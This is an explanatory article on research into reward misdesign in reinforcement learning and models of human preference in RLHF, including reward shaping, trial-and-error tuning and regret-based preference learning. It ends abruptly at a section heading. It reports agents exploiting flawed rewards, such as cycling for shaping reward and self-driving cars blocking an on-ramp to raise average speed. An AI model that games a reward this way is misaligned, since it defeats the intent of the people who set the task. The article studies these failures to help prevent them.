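# Knox, Stone, Niekum and colleagues on reward misdesign and models of human preference, 2021 to 2024

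## Reward functions, learning from preferences, and the research group

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score. People either write a formula for the score or give judgements from which a computer estimates one. Between 2021 and 2024, W. Bradley Knox, Peter Stone, Scott Niekum and several colleagues, with posts at the University of Texas at Austin, the engineering company Bosch and a few other institutions, published four papers on how such scores fail to match what people want. Two deal with formulas that engineers wrote by hand. The other two deal with formulas that a computer learned from human choices, a method that developers also use to train chatbots. In these, the researchers argue that people who use the method usually misread what a person expresses by choosing.

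### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent is in some *state* and takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. In a board game, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. A gridworld is a map of square cells that researchers use as a simple test bed. There, the state is the agent's cell and an action is a step in one of four directions. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

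The *reward function* gives the agent a number for each step. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over the whole trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and at γ = 0 only the immediate one counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Because outcomes often depend partly on chance, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

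A designer writes rewards but can easily forget that the agent maximises return. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, which draws on the group's papers, Knox illustrates this with a gridworld where the agent should reach a goal as fast as possible. A reward of −1 for every step works because the return is then the negative of the travel time. Suppose the designer instead gives 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step, which looks reasonable one step at a time. Without discounting, the agent now does best by never arriving, because it can walk back and forth and collect another 1 on every second step.

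Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people with a stake in the task would. Suppose a car's return is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, an order hardly anyone would dispute. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked.

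### Values and advantages

Three further quantities measure how good a situation or a decision is, and the papers on human preferences depend on them. The *state value* V*(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent acts optimally. The *action value* Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, wise or not, and acts optimally after that. The *optimal advantage* is the difference between them:

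A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The optimal advantage is measured relative to the best action, so it is zero for that action (or for several, if they tie) and negative for the rest.

In the earlier gridworld, each step gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, an agent five steps from the goal does best by walking straight there, so V* = −5. Its possible moves compare as follows.

| Move | Reward | Steps still needed | Q* | A* |
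|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 4 | −1 − 4 = −5 | 0 |
| Into the edge of the map, staying put | −1 | 5 | −1 − 5 = −6 | −1 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | 6 | −1 − 6 = −7 | −2 |

Moving away lowers the total reward by 2 because the agent wastes that step and then needs another to undo it. Someone could pick out the good move from the advantages without knowing anything about what comes later, but not from the rewards alone, because all three moves earn the same reward. The advantages would be the same even fifty steps from the goal, where V* is −50.

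### Reward shaping

A reward that records only final success can be very hard to learn from. An agent that receives 1 for finishing a long task and 0 otherwise may explore for a long time and receive only zeros. Designers therefore often add rewards for behaviour that they think will help, a practice called *reward shaping*.

But the additions can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on an older paper, gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so each round trip earns 1, and a bicycle that goes back and forth for ever will earn more than one that reaches the goal and stops.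 Something close to this happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards its goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The older paper supplies the standard remedy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed that the designer assign a number Φ(s), a potential, to every state and add only differences in potential:

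F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. If the four positions of the bicycle have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now forfeits 3, and riding in circles gains nothing.

The proof that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged starts from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of that equation for the original task and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with action values Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in state s loses the same amount of value, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the values of any policy shift in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward,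 apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

One notable choice of potential is Φ = V*. Five steps from the goal in the gridworld, a step towards it then earns −1 + (−4) − (−5) = 0 and a step away earns −1 + (−6) − (−5) = −2. These are the optimal advantages from the table. The shaped reward at each step now contains everything the agent needs to act well, so learning becomes easy. A designer who knew V* would have little left to learn, so in practice people guess at it. For a gridworld in which an attempted step succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used Φ = −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

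Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose initial action-value estimates come from the potential. Safe shaping can therefore be seen as a way to set initial values. That fits the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, which Knox cites with approval, to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial policy or initial values and keep it out of the reward. Knox adds that users of potential-based shaping often overlook its assumptions that the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and that the task is sure to end.

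### Learning a reward function from comparisons

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The paper popularised the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can help with such tasks because a person who cannot specify or demonstrate good behaviour may still recognise it.

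The recipe has three parts, which run at the same time. A policy acts and produces trajectories. A person watches pairs of *segments*, short stretches of those trajectories, and marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. Christiano and colleagues showed the segments as video clips of one to two seconds. A neural network learns to give each step a score, r̂, so that the scores account for the person's choices. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise r̂, as if it were a hand-written reward function.

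To get from scores to choices, the recipe needs a *preference model*, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. Christiano and colleagues added up the scores in each segment and applied the logistic function to the difference:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = Σr̂(σ₁) − Σr̂(σ₂)

The symbol σ₁ ≻ σ₂ means that the person prefers the first segment. The probability of this is one half when the two segments have equal sums, and about 88 per cent when the first segment's sum is higher by 2. The form comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons, and Elo ratings in chess convert a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

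Training adjusts r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the set D of recorded comparisons:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + μ₂ log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁)]

The sum runs over all comparisons in D. The labels (μ₁, μ₂) are (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the model gave 88 per cent to the segment the person chose, and about 2.1 if it gave that segment only 12 per cent. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. The comparisons do not determine the scores uniquely, because adding the same constant to the score of every step leaves the predictions unchanged when the two segments are equally long. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the learned rewards to average zero.

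To allow for human error, they assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. They also averaged the scores of several networks. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough for the system to learn most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had an obvious reward formula.

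Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the loss is under-specified until someone chooses a preference model, which defines the score people are assumed to use when they compare two segments. Christiano's team chose the sum of the rewards inside the segment, which Knox's group calls the *partial return*, and nearly everyone after them did the same. Any other quantity defined for single steps could replace reward in the formula. In the gridworld, a segment of two steps towards the goal and a segment of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The optimal advantages, however, add up to 0 in the first segment and −4 in the second. If people choose by summed advantages, the same fitting procedure, run on the same data,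 produces something other than a reward function.

### The authors and the four papers

Knox and Stone published on learning from human feedback in 2009, and their TAMER system learned a reward function from a human trainer years before the 2017 paper from Christiano's group. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER as a predecessor but note that it dealt with much simpler settings, where an agent could learn the desired policy fairly quickly.

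*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), the first of the four papers, surveys published reward functions for self-driving cars and finds flaws in almost all of them. The preprint appeared in April 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version online in December 2022 and in a 2023 volume. Bosch's part in the work is most visible in this paper, as four of the five authors worked for the company. Knox and Alessandro Allievi were at both its American subsidiary and UT Austin, and Holger Banzhaf and Felix Schmitt were at Bosch in Germany. Stone, the fifth author, was at UT Austin and Sony AI.

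The paper on models of human preference followed in June 2022. It proposes that people judge a segment by its *regret*, roughly how far it departs from the best decisions available. Knox and Stephane Hatgis-Kessell of UT Austin contributed equally to it. Their co-authors were Stone, Allievi, Serena Booth of MIT, and Niekum, who was affiliated with both UT Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Knox, Booth and Allievi listed Bosch among their affiliations, and Knox also listed Google Research.

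Booth led the next study, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, which examined what happens when experts keep adjusting a reward function until an agent behaves as they wish. The group presented it at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2023. Booth again listed Bosch as an affiliation, along with MIT and UT Austin, and Julie Shah of MIT joined Knox, Niekum, Stone and Allievi as a co-author.

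The last paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), returns to preferences and examines what RLHF learns if people do judge by regret. It appeared as a preprint on 3 October 2023 and in the AAAI proceedings on 24 March 2024. Booth, Stone and Niekum were again among the authors, and Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley and Sigurdur Orn Adalgeirsson of Google were new. By then no author listed Bosch as an employer, though the company still helped fund Stone's laboratory in Austin, along with the US National Science Foundation, the research offices of the US Army and Navy, and Lockheed Martin.

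## Reward functions written by hand: the driving survey and the trial-and-error experiments

It is hard to write a reward function for driving because the outcomes come in different units and somebody has to weigh them against each other. A good drive gets its passengers to their destination quickly, safely, legally and comfortably, but driving also affects pedestrians, other drivers and the climate. Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

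Engineers usually write a reward function as a weighted sum of several terms and adjust the weights. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for judging the resulting function separately from any learning algorithm.

| Check | Question to ask | A failure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward steer behaviour as well as measure outcomes, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | a flaw |
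| Preference orderings | Do people agree that one trajectory is better, while the returns rank it lower? | a flaw |
| Indifference points | Does the reward function tolerate more risk than people would? | a flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | Do trained agents show a pattern of bad behaviour that earns reward? | a flaw |
| Missing attributes | Does an outcome that people care about have no effect on the reward? | a warning |
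| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | a warning |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designer tune the reward to improve what agents learned? | a warning |
| Incomplete description | Does the publication omit part of the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions for ending a drive? | a warning |

### The driving survey

The team applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every such paper they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues devoted to driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the authors for missing details, since only one of the ten thoroughly described its agent's task.

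Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping and that two more arguably did. Designers rewarded cars for overtaking, or penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or changing lanes. Such rules are usually sensible but sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that the team studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. One of them did report that its racing car missed the best line partly because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

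To compare preference orderings, Knox and colleagues needed two trajectories that nearly everyone would rank the same way. They chose one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision seemed impossible in the remaining task. Seven of the nine gave the crashing drive the higher return.

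The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how this can happen. By the team's account, it adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage in a collision. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway has a return of about 501, while a parked car has 0.

One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. The returns also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and the team credited every drive, including the crashing one, with the best plausible rewards along the way. These assumptions probably make little difference to the ranking, because the crashing drive was ahead by 500 or more in all seven cases.

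### How much risk a reward function tolerates

The two reward functions that ranked the parked car higher could still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out, the team added a third trajectory, a successful drive, and calculated how often a car would have to succeed for driving and staying parked to have the same expected return. If p is the probability of success, this happens when

p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(idle)

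Suppose that the returns are 100 for success, −900 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then 100p − 900(1 − p) = 0, so p = 0.9, and a car at this threshold completes nine drives for each one that ends in a crash. The crashing drive covers half the route, so the distance per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 10 km route this gives 9.5 × 10 = 95 km, so any car that goes further than that between crashes will outrank a parked one.

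The published reward functions set much lower thresholds. One, for crossing intersections, gave −10 for a collision, 1 for getting across and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put, so p, the success rate at which crossing and staying put have equal expected return, is about 0.83. The route was about 20 metres long, so the threshold is 0.11 km per collision. The highest threshold among the nine reward functions was 1.02 km per collision, from a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

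For comparison, the team estimated how far drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans drive per collision by applying a 37-fold increase in risk to the ordinary crash rate for that age. Under all nine reward functions, a car could crash more often than these teenagers and still score higher than a parked car. Even the most cautious function allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes over the same distance. The estimate is very rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 to change the result.

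Engineers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. A beginner crashes constantly, so under a heavy penalty the agent may correctly learn that it does best by not moving, and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or use temporary shaping in which the crash penalty starts small and rises to its true value as the agent improves. They also point out that a penalty that suits a beginner will be too small for a competent driver. The right penalty for learning therefore depends on the agent's current skill, which should not affect how the task is defined. This argument seems right, but the paper leaves it to future work to show an agent learning to drive this way.

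### Tuning by trial and error

The survey found no spectacular loopholes, such as cars that circle for ever to collect the same reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had already removed them through tuning. All eight groups that described their design process to the team had used some form of trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Booth and colleagues later surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

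Knox and colleagues accept trial-and-error reward design in two situations. A designer may tune a shaping reward that stays separate from the true reward, and may correct the true reward after an agent's behaviour has revealed a mistake about what counts as success. Otherwise, the designer may end up with a reward function that suits one algorithm and works badly with others. Comparisons using that reward function will then favour the algorithm used for tuning. Tests in which researchers remove a component from their algorithm to see whether it helped have the same problem, because a drop in performance may only mean that they had tuned the reward with the component in place.

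Booth and colleagues call this *reward function overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. A reward function is overfitted if it performs better than some alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it, but worse on average across a wider range of settings. A setting is a combination of an algorithm, its parameters and an environment. Performance is measured by the true task metric, so the team needed a task where that metric was beyond dispute.

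The trial-and-error experiments used Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some of the moves. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The true task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

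A reward function for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each state: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The true metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so a designer may be tempted to add some reward for not being thirsty.

The team filled the list with values between −1 and 1, discarded combinations that were trivially wrong and kept 5,196. For each, they trained ten agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, and counted the steps without hunger over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates, and ranked the reward functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

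| Change of setting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A reward function's performance in one setting therefore barely predicted its performance in another. Overfitting is probably not the only cause. The discount factor affects which policy is best under a given reward function, and the filter removed only obvious mistakes, so some of the 5,196 reward functions may have described the wrong task. Chance differences between training runs also push such correlations towards zero.

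A smaller experiment avoids some of these problems. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions that human experts had written and that led to the right behaviour at least when food and water were close together, and trained agents on each with four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN, PPO and A2C. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.13. PPO and A2C, which are closely related because both adjust the policy directly, had a correlation of 0.25, and the best reward function for both was the true metric. The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] gave about 232,000 steps without hunger over training with DDQN, and 107 with A2C. The difference was smaller but still clear when the team repeated that comparison with 30 more runs.

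### How experts write rewards

The 107 functions came from a study in which 30 people each spent an hour on Hungry Thirsty. They chose a reward function, an algorithm and its parameters, and trained agents to test their choices. Each received $40, plus a $10 bonus for a result in the top ten. After the first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a four-by-four grid.

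The team tested whether a reward function encoded the task by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy did as well on the true metric as the best possible policy. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the participants' final choices passed. Only 47 per cent also passed with food and water in opposite corners, so the other 53 per cent of participants had submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task.

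The team looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier reward functions clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which gave about 138,000 steps without hunger with DDQN, and then settled on [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave about 1,000. This definition of overfitting is fairly generous, because the final choice has to do worse with only one of the three algorithms.

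Almost all participants (97 per cent) used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true metric. Booth and colleagues analysed what participants said as they worked. They found that 83 per cent had at some point chosen reward values by judging how good each state was, and that only 30 per cent had mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that it was better to be free of thirst than of hunger. The resulting reward function, [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1], looks reasonable as a set of ratings of single moments. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the small grid, and the agent is lucky enough to reach it before becoming thirsty. The agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way, earns 10 by eating for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, and loses 9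 walking back hungry and thirsty, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that spends the same 28 steps drinking earns 8.4, or about 4.8 if it is thirsty for a tenth of the time. The best policy under P25's reward function is therefore to stay at the water and never eat, which scores zero on the true metric.

The study was limited to one toy task with a known metric, which real designers often lack. Real designers also have more than an hour. All but one of the participants were students, including seven undergraduates, though all participants had used reinforcement learning in research or had at least passed a course that covered it in depth. Still, choosing four numbers should be much easier than designing a reward function for driving, and more than half of the participants got it wrong.

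### Proposed remedies

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. This makes comparisons fairer, but the designer still needs a way to tell whether the definition is right.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Booth and Knox, proposed a score for this purpose, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and Kendall's correlation measures how well the two rankings agree. For example, the car's reward function in the previous section ranked a policy that crashes one time in ten above staying parked. Adding a certain success and a certain crash makes four options, which form six pairs. Most people's ranking would differ from the reward function's only on whether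 the risky policy beats staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The score requires no true metric, and potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged as long as the trajectories in each comparison share the same distribution of starting states.

The team tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the better one 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when a chart of the rankings was added. They also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient. However, the coefficient was based on perfect information, because the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the true task metric, which was also used to judge the answers.

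Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in the sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. The preferences came from one of the authors, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips by eye. All participants could see the returns that their weights gave to each pair of clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20 per cent in the group that did not. The group that saw the coefficient also reported about 30 per cent less workload.

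The groups were so small that one participant could strongly affect the results. Four of the five participants without the score produced agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth produced one that almost always did. A higher coefficient did not always mean a better agent. One reward function with a coefficient of 0.62 led to a landing every time, while another with 0.68 never did. Participants with the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

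Muslimani and colleagues therefore also let a computer choose the weights, using a smooth version of the coefficient as the training objective. Unlike the usual cross-entropy loss, this objective is little affected by comparisons that the reward function gets badly wrong, which helps if some of the labels are mistaken. In Lunar Lander, the resulting agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, the average best lap took 271 seconds with the new objective and 278 with cross-entropy, a statistically significant difference.

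Another option is to keep the hand-written reward function and repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents this as a way to automate the trial and error that both reward-design papers describe. The method trains an agent on the flawed reward, then collects preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, which need not be very good. From these preferences it learns a correction to add to the original reward. The training objective discourages changes where the original reward ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the score of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

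Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks whose reward functions had known flaws. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed had learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that no other traffic could join. By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward function from preferences alone, on all four tasks, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. The evidence comes from only three training runs per method. In an insulin-dosing task, much longer training on the repaired reward made the agent worse.

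No people took part in these experiments. A computer generated the preferences from the true reward, on the assumption that people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher return. The team compared whole trajectories rather than the short segments common in RLHF, to reduce the harm if that assumption is wrong.

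## What a human preference expresses: partial return or regret

Whole trajectories are safer to compare than short segments because the task is over when they end. A segment stops partway through, so a person judging it may care about where it leaves the agent as well as the rewards collected along the way. The partial return model ignores where the segment leaves the agent, but the regret model that Knox and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* accounts for it.

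### The two models

When each action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a segment is

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

V*(start) is the most reward the agent could have earned from the segment's first state onwards. The bracketed sum is the reward it earned during the segment plus the most it can still earn afterwards. For the agent that starts five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step, the two segments from the earlier example compare as follows.

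| Segment | Partial return | V*(start) | V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The regret model uses the same logistic formula as before, with d = regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁). It predicts that about 98 per cent of answers will favour the steps towards the goal, instead of an even split.

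Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example with two segments, each showing a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. In the second, the car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first segment has the higher partial return because only the second includes a penalty for damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

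The formula needs a correction when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has one chance in 1,000 of paying $1,000. Buyers lose $1 on average, so the best decision is to keep the money. But someone who buys a ticket and wins is $998 ahead, and the formula above gives this person a regret of −998, as if buying had been far better than the best decision. The general definition replaces the actual outcome of each action with its expected value:

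regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −Σ A*(s, a)

Every buyer now has a regret of 1, win or lose, and everyone who keeps the money has a regret of 0. Partial return ranks the winner first. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the wording of the question.

### What unlimited preferences would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model *identifiable* if unlimited preferences that follow it are enough to recover the optimal policies. They assume a data set in which every pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, and require every reward function that minimises the loss on these data to have the same optimal policies as the reward function behind the preferences.

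With unlimited data, preferences based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies. A reward function that minimises the loss must reproduce the probability of every answer, so it must rank all segments in the same order as the true reward function does. Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal. The top of the ranking therefore consists of exactly the optimal segments, which show the optimal actions in each state. Any two reward functions that produce the same ranking must then have the same optimal policies. The proof also works for *noiseless* preferences, where a person always chooses the segment with less regret.

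Partial return can fail this test. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person with noiseless preferences who judges by partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing for either prize, so no amount of data from such a person can show whether to gamble. Under regret, both outcomes of the gamble rank above the safe option when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

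This failure occurs only when preferences contain no noise. If people make errors exactly as the logistic formula predicts, they will choose the safe option over a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Unlimited data would reveal the difference, but a real data set is unlikely to. Knox and colleagues also object to a method that works only if human errors follow one precise formula.

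The partial return model has another failure, with or without noise. Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, but it does not change the model's predictions when the segments are equally long. In the gridworld, adding 2 changes the reward per step from −1 to 1, so the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Regret does change, because different actions are now optimal. Users of partial return can determine the constant by including segments that end early and assuming that the reward after the end of the task is zero, though the people giving preferences may not make that assumption.

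Partial return has a further problem with one-step segments, because the discount factor does not affect it. The theorem favouring regret, however, assumes unlimited data, exact knowledge of regret and people who judge segments by regret.

### How people chose in the delivery task

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They learned to steer a delivery van around a gridworld, with rewards shown in dollars. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and reaching the destination earned $50. Hitting a sheep cost $50 and ended the trip. A coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments on a ten-by-ten map. The team dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences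 from 50 people.

Because the team knew the true rewards, it could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and test how well each model predicted answers that had not been used to fit it. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means that the partial return model gave a typical answer a probability of roughly 54 per cent, and the regret model roughly 57 per cent. Regret is clearly better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. One reason is that participants could also call two segments equally good, which neither model allows for.

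The team deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the difference might be smaller for randomly chosen pairs. The strict selection of participants may also have helped the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise good behaviour. But the team designed the task so that bad behaviour was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, with a separate weight for each of the three parts of the regret formula. Its loss was 0.55. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state had a weight of −0.53. Under pure regret these would be 1 and −1, and under pure partial return both would be 0. People therefore gave the value of a segment's end state almost as much weight as the rewards along the way, but gave the value of its start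 state only about half the weight that regret requires.

### From preferences to policies

Learning a reward function is harder with regret than with partial return. Calculating regret requires the optimal values V* and Q*, which change with every adjustment to the learned reward function, so in principle the algorithm would have to solve the whole task again each time.

The team avoided this with *successor features*. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as moves made and sheep hit. For each policy, the computer calculates only once how much of each feature to expect from every state. Multiplying these amounts by the weights and adding the results gives the policy's value under any reward function of this form. For instance, a policy that reaches the destination in six moves has a value of 50 − 6 = 44 if each move subtracts 1, and 50 − 12 = 38 if each move subtracts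 2. The computer does this for a collection of policies and uses approximately the highest value as its estimate of V*.

The estimate is good only if the collection includes a fairly good policy for each reward function that comes up during learning. For the delivery task, the team derived the policies from 70 randomly generated reward functions and excluded any policy that was optimal under the true rewards. A complex task would need a larger collection, and someone would have to find suitable features. Even with the six features of the delivery task, learning was slower than with partial return. The loss also sometimes jumped, so the team kept the best result from each run. A later method, Contrastive Preference Learning, avoids these calculations by learning a policy directly from preferences.

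The team first tested both models on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, training each model on artificial preferences that followed its own assumptions. The table gives the number of tasks in which the resulting policy was near-optimal, meaning it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1.

| Preferences per task | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
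| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better at every data set size, but the team assumed in these tests that people follow the model exactly. When the team swapped the data sets, learning with partial return from regret-based answers worked better than the reverse. The regret model's performance may therefore drop more when people depart from it.

With about 180 or more human answers, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies had slightly higher returns in nearly every case. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal performance more often.

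Partial return did this well only with data from a second stage of collection, which Knox and colleagues ran solely to improve its results. With the 1,437 preferences from the first stage, the regret model scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random behaviour. The same thing happened when the team removed only the pairs with segments that ended early, which suggests that the constant shift was the cause. However, when the team applied the reward functions learned from human answers to 100 other maps, it found no significant difference between the models.

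### Other accounts of what people judge

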